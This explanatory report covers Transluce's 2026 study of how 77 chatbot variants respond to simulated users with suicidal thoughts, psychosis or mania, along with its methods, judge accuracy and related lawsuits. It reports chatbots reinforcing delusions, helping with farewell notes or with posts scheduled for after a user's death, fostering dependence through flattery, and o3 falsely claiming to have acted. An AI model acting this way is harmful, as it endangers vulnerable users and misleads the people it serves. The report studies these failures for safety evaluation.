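# Transluce's 2026 study of how 77 chatbot variants respond to users in crisis

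## What the study was and why it was done

On August 31, 2026, Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that tests AI systems, published an evaluation of how chatbots respond to people in a mental health crisis. The nonprofit ran more than 50,000 conversations between 77 variants of AI models and simulated users, which were AI models instructed to write like a person with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. AI judges then scored each conversation for 14 behaviors. The newer models almost never endorsed suicide or helped bring it about, and they pointed users toward human help more often than older models did. They also reinforced delusions and mania less, in roughly 2% to 36% of conversations depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. They did worse when a user presented something connected with their own possible suicide as an ordinary task. Most models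 were still too willing to help with suicide-related fiction or a farewell note when the user's distress should have been apparent, according to Axios' *Study*, a news report from the day of the release.

### Transluce and the models it tested

Jacob Steinhardt and Sarah Schwettmann launched Transluce in October 2024. Steinhardt runs an AI safety group at the University of California, Berkeley, and Schwettmann is now Transluce's chief scientist. *Fund scalable democratic oversight of AI*, a Transluce fundraising appeal, explains their reasoning. AI systems produce far more text than people can read, so other AI systems have to do much of the reading. Outsiders should run those systems, because developers have a conflict of interest when they judge their own products. Before the mental health study, Transluce had tested OpenAI's o3 model ahead of its release and found that it falsely claimed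 to have taken actions for users. Transluce's automated searches had also found open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with a tendency to recommend self-harm.

According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, Transluce takes no money that would give a funder control over its findings, and it had carried out no paid evaluations as of November 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI themselves gave it nothing, but donations from Anthropic employees made up 32% of its 2025 revenue and donations from OpenAI employees another 6%.

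The study covered models from eight developers: OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta, SpaceXAI (Grok), Thinking Machines, and two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. The oldest models dated from May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, and the newest from July 2026, weeks before publication. A model variant is one version or configuration of a model, so several of the 77 can share a familiar name.

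The same model can also behave differently depending on whether a tester reaches it through an API or a consumer app. Software developers and most evaluators use an API, a programming interface that passes text directly to the model and returns its reply. Most other people use a consumer app such as ChatGPT, in which the company adds its own instructions, filters and interface features. One such feature is the resource banner, a notice with crisis-line details that the app displays separately from the model's reply. Transluce made its main comparison of old and new models through APIs, partly because the companies had already withdrawn the older models from their apps.

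### What the clinical terms mean

Suicidal ideation means thinking about ending one's life. It ranges from a passing wish not to wake up to a definite plan and the intent to carry it out. Clinicians try to find out where in that range someone is, because the response depends on it. A chatbot has only the person's typed words, which may include very little of what they are thinking.

Psychosis is a state in which a person loses contact with reality in some respect. They may hear voices that nobody else hears, or their thinking may become too disordered to follow. It occurs in schizophrenia, bipolar disorder and severe depression, and under the influence of some drugs. One of its main symptoms is the delusion, a false belief that the person holds firmly despite plain evidence against it and that their culture or religion does not account for. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive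 conversations* (2025) gives an example in which a frightened user writes that aircraft are targeting them and stealing their thoughts. The model reply that OpenAI presents as good acknowledges the fear, states plainly that no aircraft can take or insert thoughts, and suggests people to contact. A reply that speculated about who was flying the aircraft would be delusion reinforcement, which means affirming or building on a false belief that the user appears to hold because of illness.

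Mania is a period of abnormally high or irritable mood and unusual energy, usually lasting a week or more. People in a manic episode often sleep very little, talk fast, feel exceptionally gifted or important, and take risks with money or safety that they later regret. Some also become psychotic. Mania is difficult for a chatbot built to be encouraging because it can look like enthusiasm. A user who asks at four in the morning for help putting all their savings into a new company may be ill or simply an entrepreneur.

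### How many users are in crisis

The best-known estimates of how many chatbot users may be in crisis come from OpenAI. In October 2025, the company estimated that 0.15% of people who used ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

OpenAI gave no user total with these estimates, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, put weekly users at more than 800 million that October, the news site Tech.eu reported. On that base, 0.15% is about 1.2 million people a week and 0.07% is about 560,000. The radio network NPR later used a base of 900 million in *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) and calculated that over 1.35 million people a week express suicidal plans or intent.

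These totals are all estimates. OpenAI called its figures an initial analysis and warned that they might change materially as its methods and definitions developed. The conversations are hard to count mainly because they are so rare. OpenAI compared the task to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Among a million people, a hypothetical test that caught every sick person and wrongly flagged just 1% of healthy ones would flag 100 people who were sick and about 10,000 who were not. OpenAI published no error rates for its own detection, so outsiders cannot work out how many of the 0.15% are false alarms.

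The 0.15% figure also leaves out people who hint at a crisis or say nothing, because it covers only explicit indicators. Adding the two percentages together would count some people twice, since one user can show signs of both kinds of crisis. The figures suggest that roughly hundreds of thousands to a couple of million ChatGPT users show such signs each week. They do not measure whether talking to ChatGPT made those people better or worse.

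Individual cases do not settle that either. Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. Months later her best friend asked to see her laptop and found nearly 1,800 pages of her conversations with ChatGPT in the role of a therapist called Harry. She had told it what she had kept from her parents, her human therapist and the friend. NPR, which obtained the record from her mother, reported that ChatGPT had recommended 988, the US crisis line, and that it is unclear whether she ever contacted the line. Her parents chose not to sue, but her mother believes that the chatbot kept her from opening up to other people. It is also possible that she would have hidden her condition anyway and simply used the chatbot to write it down.

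### The lawsuits

The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager from Orange County, California, sued OpenAI on August 26, 2025, over his death by suicide. They claimed wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, which holds a manufacturer responsible for harm from a defective product even if it was careful. They allege that OpenAI could have blocked conversations about self-harm with the technology it already used to block requests for copyrighted material, but chose not to, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

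A second well-known case concerns delusions. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. Both their estates have sued OpenAI. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT validated his belief that she was spying on him and convinced him that he had a divine purpose. OpenAI tried and failed to stop his estate's suit, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

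At the end of January 2026, a San Francisco judge brought the California state cases together so that one court could handle their shared evidence and legal questions. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13 cases, including the Raine case and the suit for Adams's estate; other accounts say 12. Tech Justice Law, which represents several of the plaintiffs, says in its *Case Update* that the cases arose from GPT-4o, one of the older models that did badly in Transluce's tests. The test results give the plaintiffs some support, but it is limited because Transluce could test GPT-4o only through the API, and the people in these cases had used the app.

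By December 1, 2026, the group had grown to 33 lawsuits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). One of the newest concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. His father told the broadcaster KQED that ChatGPT had led his son to believe that a person of his character was bound to suffer (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, 2026). The family alleges that when Mathias wrote about suicide in late March, ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services. They also allege that it later helped him schedule social media posts to appear after his death. If that is accurate, it is a real-world example of the weakness Transluce found in newer models, which is helping with a practical task without acting on what the task implies. The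 conversations took place about five months after OpenAI announced its October 2025 improvements.

State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida did so in June 2026, and on October 14, six weeks after Transluce published its study, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed eight more suits. Their main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims that its products were safe (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The harms the states allege include assisting with suicide or failing to discourage it, and encouraging paranoia and delusions. They also cite the models' flattery and imitation of human feeling as evidence that OpenAI was trying to make users dependent.

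OpenAI's main legal defense in the coordinated cases is that ChatGPT is a service, not a product. If the court agrees, the stricter rules of product liability will not apply. The families argue that some of OpenAI's design decisions, such as favoring emotional closeness over safety, are defects like any other. Focal News reported that the question was still in dispute at the start of December 2026.

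OpenAI spokesperson Gaby Raila told NPR that the company trains ChatGPT to recognize signs of risk, including indirect ones that emerge over time, to refuse to give harmful information and to direct people to help. Google also faces lawsuits over suicides, according to Axios. In response to Transluce's findings, Google said that Gemini "continues to improve", and Anthropic said that it had invested heavily in safeguards, including classifiers, programs that look for signs of crisis during a conversation.

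### Why an outside test was needed

The companies had evidence that their models were improving, but they had largely produced it themselves. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that its updated GPT-5 met the company's standards in 91% of a set of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. On difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar conditions, the score rose from 27% to 92%. OpenAI had written the standards, chosen the conversations and built the automated grading. Clinicians it brought in to review replies also preferred the new model, but they agreed with one another on whether a reply was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time. When clinicians disagree that often, the results depend a good deal on who writes the standards. OpenAI had also tested only its own models, so the scores could not be used to compare ChatGPT with Claude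 or Gemini.

The court cases concern real people and real harm, but each rests on one person's history with one chatbot, and nobody can rerun that history with a different model to see whether it would have ended differently. Simulation let Transluce present the same invented person to every model, old and new, and compare the replies without exposing anyone in crisis to a bad one. The results describe what the models wrote, not how a real person would have reacted, and even the comparison between models depends on how closely the simulated user resembles someone in crisis.

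## How a person in crisis is simulated

A simulated user begins as a written persona that describes an invented person's circumstances, their state of mind and what they want from the chatbot. An AI model is given the persona and told to write as that person would. It sends an opening message to the chatbot being tested and bases its next message on the reply. After several rounds, an automated judge scores the conversation.

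In an invented example, a persona might describe a 34-year-old warehouse supervisor who has slept three hours a night for a week, believes he has found a flaw in how banks price loans, and wants help with a letter resigning from his job. The first message might ask only for help with the letter. The lack of sleep might come up four messages later, as a boast. The model under test sees only the messages, not the persona, so it has to infer that the man may be manic. The evaluators know the persona and can check whether the model's behavior changed once the signs appeared.

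*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, Nature Medicine, 2026) describes a similar test, called SIM-VAIL, in detail. Three psychiatrists wrote 30 user profiles by pairing each of five vulnerabilities with each of six aims. The vulnerabilities were depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment, which involves a strong fear of abandonment. The aims included getting a belief confirmed, getting permission for something risky, and coming to rely on the chatbot emotionally. A depressed user who wants reassurance and a depressed user who romanticizes suffering were separate profiles. The psychiatrists barred the simulated users from asking outright for step-by-step help with self-harm, violence or crime, so that any harmful reply would result from how the chatbot handled an ambiguous conversation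 rather than a blatant request.

### Why every model meets the same people

Transluce built 157 simulated users and repeated the same profiles across models. Real conversations don't allow the same comparison, because no two users ever have the same conversation twice, as Transluce points out, and because people choose their own chatbots. Those who choose Grok may differ in age, mood and purpose from those who choose Claude. If one company's logs contained more replies that fed delusions, the cause could be the model or the people using it. Comparing an old model with a new one has the same problem, since the user population changed between 2024 and 2026. Using the same personas for every model rules out differences between users as an explanation.

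The personas stay the same, but the conversations soon diverge. If one model asks the warehouse supervisor how he has been sleeping and another starts drafting his letter, his second message to each will differ. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) instead tested 15 models with the same fixed script of 30 messages, one per day, in which a stressed and isolated man moves from mildly odd experiences to psychotic ideas. Only Claude Opus 4.1 did not complete the series, because it ended the conversation at the last message instead of answering it.

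A script makes the comparison exact because every model answers the same messages, but the man in it cannot respond to what a model says. His message on day 12 is equally suspicious whether the reply on day 11 tried to calm him or encouraged his suspicion. An adaptive simulated user can calm down, change the subject or press harder, so a model's early mistakes can affect the rest of the conversation. However, two models no longer answer identical messages, so some of the difference between their scores may come from chance differences in how the conversations developed.

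Weilnhammer and colleagues ran every pairing of user and model three times, which reduces the effect of chance on the scores. The reliability of a single run was 0.75, where 1 is perfect, so roughly a quarter of the variation in scores came from chance differences between runs of the same pairing. Averaging the three runs raised reliability to 0.9.

### The size of the test

Transluce reports over 50,000 conversations and over 1 million messages. The 157 simulated users and 77 model variants make 12,089 possible pairs, which works out to about four conversations per pair. Each conversation averages about 20 messages, ten from the user and ten from the model. These averages are calculated from the published totals, not taken from the stated design. Transluce may have run some pairs more often than others, and some conversations may have been much longer.

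The same division gives about 650 conversations per variant, but four conversations with one persona provide less information than conversations with four different personas would. If a model shows some behavior in 30% of its conversations and all 650 are independent, the 95% margin of error is about ±3.5 percentage points. If repeat conversations with the same persona add nothing new, the effective sample is 157 and the margin is about ±7 points. The actual margin should be between these two figures. It is larger for behaviors that apply only to some of the users, such as those with delusions. It is smaller for comparisons between two models, because both were tested with the same personas. A gap of two or three points between models is therefore weak evidence that one is better, while the gap between GPT-4o's generation and the newest models on delusions is far too large for sampling error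 to explain.

### What a rate on this test set means

Transluce designed many of the 157 simulated users as difficult edge cases. This suits a test meant to find failures, since easy cases would show little difference between good models. But the resulting behavior rates apply only to this test set. If a model reinforces delusions in 20% of the relevant simulated conversations, it can't be assumed to do so in 20% of its conversations with real people, or even with real people who have delusions.

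The gap between a model's failure rate in testing and its failure rate among real users depends on the mix of cases in each. If a model fails in 50% of hard cases and 10% of ordinary ones, it will fail 30% of the time on a test set split evenly between the two. If only one in twenty real users is a hard case, it will fail 12% of the time among them. No one has published the real mix, so Transluce's rates can't be converted into a number of people affected. The mix can also change how models rank, if one is weak on hard cases and another on ordinary ones.

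Weilnhammer and colleagues had a judge score each conversation from 1 to 10 for concerning behavior. Among simulated users with a disorder, scores were highest for those with psychosis or mania and lowest for those with obsessive-compulsive disorder. The chatbots' behavior was much less concerning with psychologically healthy simulated users who had the same six aims. Adding more users with mania to such a test would therefore make nearly every chatbot look worse without any change in the chatbots themselves.

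All of Transluce's simulated users were in crisis, so the study also provides little evidence of how well a chatbot helps someone through an ordinary bad week. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), which presents a test the company released three weeks after Transluce's, argues that most evaluations have focused on emergencies, leaving the wider range of mental health conversations poorly understood.

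### What OpenAI and Anthropic supplied

People don't write to a chatbot the way they speak to a psychiatrist, so a team that writes personas from clinical knowledge alone may portray the illness accurately but still write unrealistic messages. Transluce needed information that only the chatbot companies hold to find out how people write to chatbots.

OpenAI and Anthropic scanned their users' chats and sent Transluce anonymized patterns, but not the conversations themselves. The scan covered a week of chats, according to Axios' newsletter item *AI safety gaps* (2026), though the longer web version gives only "a set timeframe". Transluce then used the patterns to revise its simulated users so that they wrote more like real ones. It has released MHUsage, a dataset that describes how people talk to ChatGPT and Claude about mental health in a form meant to protect their privacy. A second dataset,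 SimMH-Chat, contains the personas, transcripts, scoring rules and more than a million judging results from the simulations.

A separate Anthropic program lets outside researchers learn from private chats without reading them. Researchers propose questions, and Anthropic helps them set up its analysis tool, Anthropic Insights, to answer them. They first try the setup on WildChat, a public collection of AI conversations, to see what the output looks like before the tool analyzes any Claude user's data. In this kind of arrangement, outsiders depend on the company to run the analysis properly and cannot search the original chats for anything it missed.

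The usage patterns came from OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the eight developers whose models Transluce tested. Google DeepMind gave Transluce special access for comparing its API with its app, but Transluce does not credit it with usage data. The simulated users who talked to Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek were therefore modeled partly on people who use ChatGPT and Claude. If Grok's users write about their troubles differently, the test could misjudge how Grok treats them. This is a smaller concern when comparing OpenAI's models with each other, or Anthropic's with each other.

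### Whether simulated patients behave like real ones

The main objection to this method is that an AI model playing a patient may not behave like one. Companies train these models to be helpful, clear and agreeable, and people in crisis often aren't. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) reports that assistant models make poor simulated users because they are too cooperative, which can make the chatbot under test look better than it is. They also rarely end a conversation. In coding and math tasks, replacing the usual simulated user with a model trained to imitate users cut GPT-4o's score from 74.6% to 57.4%.

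That figure can't be assumed to hold for mental health, but the same mechanism could easily apply. Suppose a chatbot suggests calling a crisis line. An overly agreeable simulated user thanks it and says they feel a little better, and the conversation ends well. A real person might ignore the suggestion, or say that they tried the line once and hung up. Replying to that person would be a harder test for the chatbot, but a conversation with the agreeable simulated user never gets that far.

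Hoang, Mehri and colleagues (2026) note that safety constraints and the great variety among depressed patients also complicate simulating them. They built PSI-Bench, a set of automatic measures, because earlier checks relied on AI judges with vague instructions and did not examine whether simulated patients differed enough from one another. A large set of personas is much less useful if they all sound like the same articulate, sad person.

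*SIM-VAIL under review*

The same argument came up in the peer review of SIM-VAIL. One referee, whose comments appear in the review file for *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, objected that the study relied entirely on simulated conversations and automated scoring, without enough human checking. Another observed that illness appears differently depending on a person's gender, ethnicity and education. In response, Weilnhammer and colleagues recruited 27 doctors, who rated how realistic the simulated users' messages were. Their average rating was 4.15 out of 5. The doctors gave the top rating, "reads as genuine", 44% of the time and judged 1% of the exchanges clearly artificial. The first referee called the new evidence powerful.

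The doctors' review is good evidence that individual messages are believable, but of little more. Each doctor saw one message and one reply at a time, so none of them judged whether a simulated person was coherent over a whole conversation. They judged whether they could imagine a real person writing such a message, which is an easier standard to meet than whether real patients typically write that way. Of the ten doctors who stated a specialty, six were family doctors or general practitioners, three were non-specialists and one was an anesthesiologist. Microsoft, which makes the Copilot chatbot and employs one of the study's lead authors, paid for the review.

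SIM-VAIL tested nine chatbots three times on each of 30 profiles, for a total of 810 conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored best and Grok 4 worst. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same developer, except for Grok, which matches the direction of change Transluce found. The main simulated user and the judge were both Claude models, which might have favored Claude. When Weilnhammer and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5 in both roles, Claude Sonnet 4.5's average score worsened from 1.02 to 1.9, but this was still better than the 3.02 GPT-5 had received in the original test. They conclude that Claude's lead is not explained by the simulated user and judge coming from the same model family. The evidence for this is a little weaker than they suggest, because they did not retest the other chatbots with GPT-5 in those roles. The check also shows that scores can change when a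 different model plays the user and judges the result.

In a further experiment, the researchers found the first seriously concerning reply in a conversation, rewrote the user's preceding message to be calmer, and had the chatbot answer again. The new replies were much less concerning. A chatbot's score therefore depends heavily on how hard the simulated user pushes, and SIM-VAIL's users were told to stay in character while trying to draw out a failure. The real risk could be higher or lower than SIM-VAIL measured. Weilnhammer and colleagues describe their results as a "risk floor", since 30 profiles cannot cover everything that happens in real life, but this is doubtful because every conversation also has a user who is trying to make the chatbot fail, which could raise the measured risk.

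Short conversations limit both studies. SIM-VAIL stopped each conversation after at most ten messages from the user, which is about the average in Transluce's test. A referee pointed out that some users in recent tragedies had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot. In SIM-VAIL, concerning behavior increased as conversations went on, most steeply in those involving mania or psychosis. If that trend continues past the tenth exchange, short tests will understate what happens to the heaviest users, though neither study shows by how much.

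*What real conversations add*

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) argues that safety tests should include audits of real use. Four of its six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes the mental health chatbot Ash. The researchers ran four published safety tests on Ash and on general-purpose models, then examined 20,000 real conversations from Ash users who had agreed to share their data for research.

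The published tests gave very different impressions of the same models. On two of them, GPT-5.2 and nearly every other model scored almost perfectly. On a third, GPT-5.2 produced harmful content in 29% of its replies to prompts about suicide and self-harm, compared with 0.4% for Ash. Any one of these tests alone would have given the wrong idea of how safe GPT-5.2 was.

In the audit of 20,000 real conversations, an AI judge flagged 800 as possibly involving suicide or self-injury. Ash's separate safety program had already caught 456 of them. Clinicians read the other 344 and confirmed a risk in 80. Ash itself had given crisis resources in 77 of those, and the other three all concerned self-injury without suicidal intent. Clinicians also read 600 conversations picked at random and found six that involved suicide or self-injury. Ash had given resources in all six, and the judge had flagged them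 all. With so few cases, however, the result is statistically compatible with a judge that misses nearly half of such conversations.

One user in the audit invented a code in which shapes stood for things like suicidal thoughts and colors showed how close the user was to acting. Later messages used only the code. The safety program missed them, but the chatbot had the user's earlier explanation, so it recognized their meaning and offered help. A clinician writing personas would probably not think of such a code. Real conversations contain many oddities like this, and even carefully written, Transluce's 157 personas will miss most of them.

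The audit does not show how much simulated tests differ from real use. The published tests mostly measured whether a model produced harmful text, while the audit measured whether a user at risk received crisis resources. The tests also used Ash's model on its own, while the audit covered the full app with its safety program. Either difference could explain a gap between the results. None of the four tests used an adaptive simulated user like Transluce's, so the criticism applies more directly to fixed lists of prompts. The audit also had no real ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini conversations for comparison. Ash's maker benefits from the case for auditing real use, because it has real conversations to audit and its product did well in them.

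Slingshot AI has also produced some of the better evidence in favor of simulation. *DIAL* (2025) describes a simulated user that the company's researchers trained to be hard to tell from a real one in mental health conversations. The trained version showed the negative and resistant behavior of real users, which an ordinary model given a written instruction did not. Its results correlated strongly with how chatbot versions performed in practice, and it reproduced the results of A/B tests, in which a company gives two versions to different groups of real users and compares them. A specially trained simulated user can therefore predict which of two chatbots will do better with real people, at least for one kind of support chatbot.

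*Transluce's answer*

Transluce justifies simulation mostly on practical grounds, because the method puts no one in crisis at risk and allows comparisons that real use does not. Transluce checked its simulated users and automated judges with human labeling, automated diagnostics, and anonymized usage data from OpenAI and Anthropic.

The comparison with usage data is the most distinctive of these checks, since SIM-VAIL had nothing like it. It can show whether simulated users raise the same subjects as real ones and write in a similar way. It is less useful for judging how a particular person would react to a particular reply, which is where overly agreeable simulated users go wrong. Google Research's *ConvApparel* proposes testing this by training a simulated user only on conversations with a good chatbot, then having it talk to a bad one. A faithful simulation should become frustrated, as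 people did with the bad chatbot. A mental health version would need records of how people in crisis responded to poor replies, which companies have good reasons to guard closely.

Another approach is to have clinicians interview the simulated patient, which lets them notice contradictions between answers that a doctor reading one message could not. In *SimAI* (2026), 30 mental health professionals and trainees did this. Each patient ran on a map of linked thoughts, emotions, behaviors and physical sensations, and different parts of the map became active as the conversation changed. The interviewers rated these patients as more authentic than those built with the comparison methods.

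Transluce published its personas and transcripts, so outside clinicians can look for such contradictions in the conversations. Testing whether another simulated user would produce the same results also requires the software. Schwettmann told Axios that Transluce planned to release its evaluation tools by the end of 2026.

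## Fourteen behaviors and how they were scored

Transluce used automated judges to check the finished conversations for 14 target behaviors, each a specific thing a chatbot might do. The judges decided only whether each behavior happened. Some behaviors are harmful, such as endorsing suicide, and others are helpful, such as putting the user in touch with human support, so whether a high rate is good depends on the behavior.

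Scoring the behaviors separately matters because one reply can be both helpful and harmful. Axios reported that newer models increasingly mix the two, for example by urging a user to seek support while writing the suicide-related story the user asked for. Older models more often produced the harmful material with no safety response. A single overall score would require deciding how much providing a crisis-line number makes up for writing a farewell note, whereas separate scores record both.

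### What the behaviors are

Transluce defined the behaviors with a working group of more than 30 clinical experts from organizations including the American Psychological Association, Harvard Medical School, Stanford and Crisis Text Line, which supports people in crisis by text message. Transluce calls seven of the 14 behaviors clinically validated, meaning that their effect on people in crisis is well understood. The other seven are exploratory behaviors that Transluce identified while running the evaluation, and their effect is less clear.

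Creative writing and role-play about suicide are less clear-cut than some of the other behaviors. Clinicians have much less doubt that it is harmful for a chatbot to endorse suicide, help bring it about, or reinforce delusions and mania, and that it is helpful to connect a user with human support. Practical support for preparing to die, such as help with a farewell note, is harder to classify because Transluce discusses it alongside creative writing but calls only the writing a "gray area."

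Transluce probably added the exploratory behaviors to the list because it saw models doing them. If so, their rates were likely to be high from the start, whereas developers have spent years training their models to avoid some of the clinically validated behaviors. The contrast between newer models' good results on obvious crises and their weaker results on fiction is therefore partly due to how the behaviors were chosen. Comparisons between two models on the same behavior avoid this problem.

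The standards are not final, even though they are labeled "clinically validated." Bentley (2026) points out in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* that there are no universal guidelines yet on what a chatbot must do when a user may be suicidal. A large panel from several institutions is a better source of definitions than one company's staff, but its members are still applying what they know about human helpers to a new kind of conversation.

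### From a conversation to a rate

The judge follows a rubric, a written rule for what counts. Suppose the judge is scoring whether the chatbot reinforced a delusion. In the invented case of the warehouse supervisor who thinks he has found a flaw in how banks price loans, a reply that called his discovery potentially worth millions would clearly count. A reply that polished his resignation letter without mentioning the discovery is harder to classify, and two careful readers could disagree unless the rubric covers it.

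The behavior rate is the number of yes answers divided by the number of conversations scored. If a judge finds delusion reinforcement in 60 of a model's 300 scored conversations, the rate is 20%.

Transluce released an average of about 20 judging results per conversation. There were only 14 behaviors, so the judges probably answered several questions about some behaviors or judged some conversations more than once.

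*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes how to turn a long rubric into a chain of small questions. VERA-MH is an open-source test of how chatbots handle suicide risk, made by Spring Health, a New York mental health company. It rates five aspects of a conversation: whether the chatbot notices signs of risk, asks about them, guides the user to human care, is supportive, and stays within the limits of what an AI should do. The judge works through up to 35 questions, most of them yes or no, and each answer determines the next question. For each aspect, the questions start with the most serious failures. The first yes sets the rating, and the judge skips the rest of that aspect's questions. A chatbot earns the top rating, "best practice", only if the judge answers no to all of them.

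In early versions, the judge received the whole rubric at once, and nobody could tell why it gave the ratings it did. Asking one narrow question at a time made clinicians more consistent with one another and with the judge. It also lets developers see which failure kept their chatbot from getting the top rating.

A rate also depends on which conversations a test counts, so two tests can produce very different rates for the same conduct. VERA-MH excludes conversations in which the judge sees no suicide risk. If 50 of 100 conversations involve risk and a chatbot fails in 20 of those 50, its failure rate is 20% of all conversations but 40% of those involving risk.

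How well a chatbot seems to handle suicide risk depends even more on the exact question raters answer. In Bentley's study, clinicians applied the VERA-MH rubric to 90 simulated conversations. They faulted the chatbot for failing to flag a sign of risk in only 1.5% of their ratings, but in 53% they faulted it for failing to check whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was currently unsafe.

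### How judge errors change the rates

A judge can miss a behavior that occurred or report one that did not. Its sensitivity is the share of real cases it catches, and its specificity is the share of clean conversations it correctly leaves alone. If a behavior truly occurs in a share *p* of conversations, the rate the judge reports is:

measured rate = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)

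The first term counts the real cases the judge catches, and the second counts its false alarms. The table below applies the formula to 1,000 conversations, assuming a judge with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity. These two percentages are illustrative and do not come from Transluce.

| True rate | Real cases caught | False alarms | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | about 20 | about 2.9% |
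| 20% | 180 | 16 | 19.6% |
| 75% | 675 | 5 | 68% |

If the true rate of a behavior is 1%, the judge's measured rate is nearly three times too high, and about two-thirds of the conversations it flags are false alarms. As in screening for a rare disease, false alarms among the 990 clean conversations in every 1,000 outnumber the ten real cases. If the true rate is 75%, the judge's figure is somewhat too low but still broadly right.

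Differences between models also shrink, but not by much. With this judge, any gap in measured rates is 88% of the true gap, because 0.90 + 0.98 − 1 = 0.88. Correcting Transluce's results for delusions and mania would change the newest models' range from 2%–36% to about 0%–39%. The range for GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 would change from 69%–82% to about 76%–91%, so the gap between the generations would widen slightly. But a difference between one model at 2% and another at 3% could easily come from the judge alone.

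Judge errors are less of a concern when the reported rate is very close to zero. A judge that wrongly flagged 2% of clean conversations would report a rate of around 2% even for a model that never misbehaved. Transluce found almost no instances of newer models endorsing or facilitating suicide, so its judges cannot have wrongly flagged many conversations for those behaviors. They could have missed some cases, but they would have to miss nearly all of them to hide a serious problem.

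All of this assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rate for every model, which may not be true.

### How well judges match clinicians

People check a judge by reading a sample of conversations, applying the same rubric, and comparing their answers with the judge's. Transluce used this kind of human labeling, along with automated diagnostics and the anonymized usage data from OpenAI and Anthropic. Its announcement describes these checks in one sentence and refers readers to the full interactive report for details.

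Human labeling works best for common behaviors. If a behavior occurs in 1% of conversations, a random sample of 500 will contain about five cases, and each one the judge misses lowers its estimated sensitivity by 20 percentage points. Labelers can read extra conversations that the judge flagged, but this mostly reveals false alarms. To find misses, they have to read many conversations the judge didn't flag.

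Researchers usually report agreement as a score that corrects for chance. One such score, Cohen's kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, describes a test led from the MIT Media Lab that covers AI's effects on people generally, from learning to privacy. The majority view of their experts matched an automated judge in 83.3% of the cases reviewed. Two raters who answered yes or no by tossing coins would agree half the time, and 83.3% is two-thirds of the way from 50% to 100%, so kappa is 0.667.

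*The VERA-MH validation*

Bentley's study is a more direct guide to how AI judges perform on suicide risk. Three models each played ten simulated users in conversations with three chatbots (GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro), producing 90 conversations. Three licensed clinicians from a pool of six rated each conversation independently, without knowing which chatbot they were reading. Four AI models then judged the same conversations by the same rubric.

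The clinicians agreed with one another at 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, a similar chance-corrected scale. The study treated 0.70 as the minimum for reliable agreement. The judges matched the clinicians' majority view at 0.77 to 0.82, depending on the model. A majority view is easier to agree with because it reduces the effect of individual clinicians' mistakes, so these figures don't show that a judge was better than a clinician. When Bentley treated one of the judges, GPT-4o, as a fourth rater, overall agreement was 0.76, almost the same as among the clinicians alone.

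The judges did less well at catching the worst failures. The clinicians' majority gave the lowest rating, "high potential for harm", 106 times out of 450. The weakest judge caught 82 of those and the strongest caught 90, so sensitivity ranged from 77% to 85%. GPT-4o gave the lowest rating 98 times. Since 82 to 90 of those were correct, it must have raised 8 to 16 false alarms among the other 344 ratings, a rate of roughly 2% to 5%. With errors of that size, a behavior that occurred 1% of the time would be measured at about 3% to 5%. Transluce's judges may be better or worse, since they used different rubrics, but the invented judge in the table is not unreasonably bad.

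Repeating the judging would not remove these errors, because a judge that misreads a certain kind of reply will tend to misread it every time. Each judge agreed with itself at 0.92 to 0.98 over five runs, while the four judges agreed with one another at only 0.78.

The judges also may not be equally accurate for every chatbot. When GPT-4o was the judge, its agreement with the clinicians was 0.92 on its own conversations but only 0.71 on Gemini 3's. GPT-4o's familiarity with its own style could explain some of this gap, though the other judges showed a similar pattern. The clinicians had also found longer, many-sided replies harder to rate consistently. This is a concern for Transluce's comparison of old and new models, because newer models more often mix help and harm in the same reply.

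The result on delusions holds despite this concern. Suppose a judge caught 90% of cases in the older models but only 60% in the newer ones, with 98% specificity for both. The worst of the newest models would then have a true rate of about 59%, well below the 76% for the best of the three older ones. But the ranking among the newest models could change.

Judges also agreed more closely with clinicians when the simulated user was at imminent risk or spoke openly about it. Transluce included many difficult edge cases, where both the judge and the chatbot can more easily miss signs of danger.

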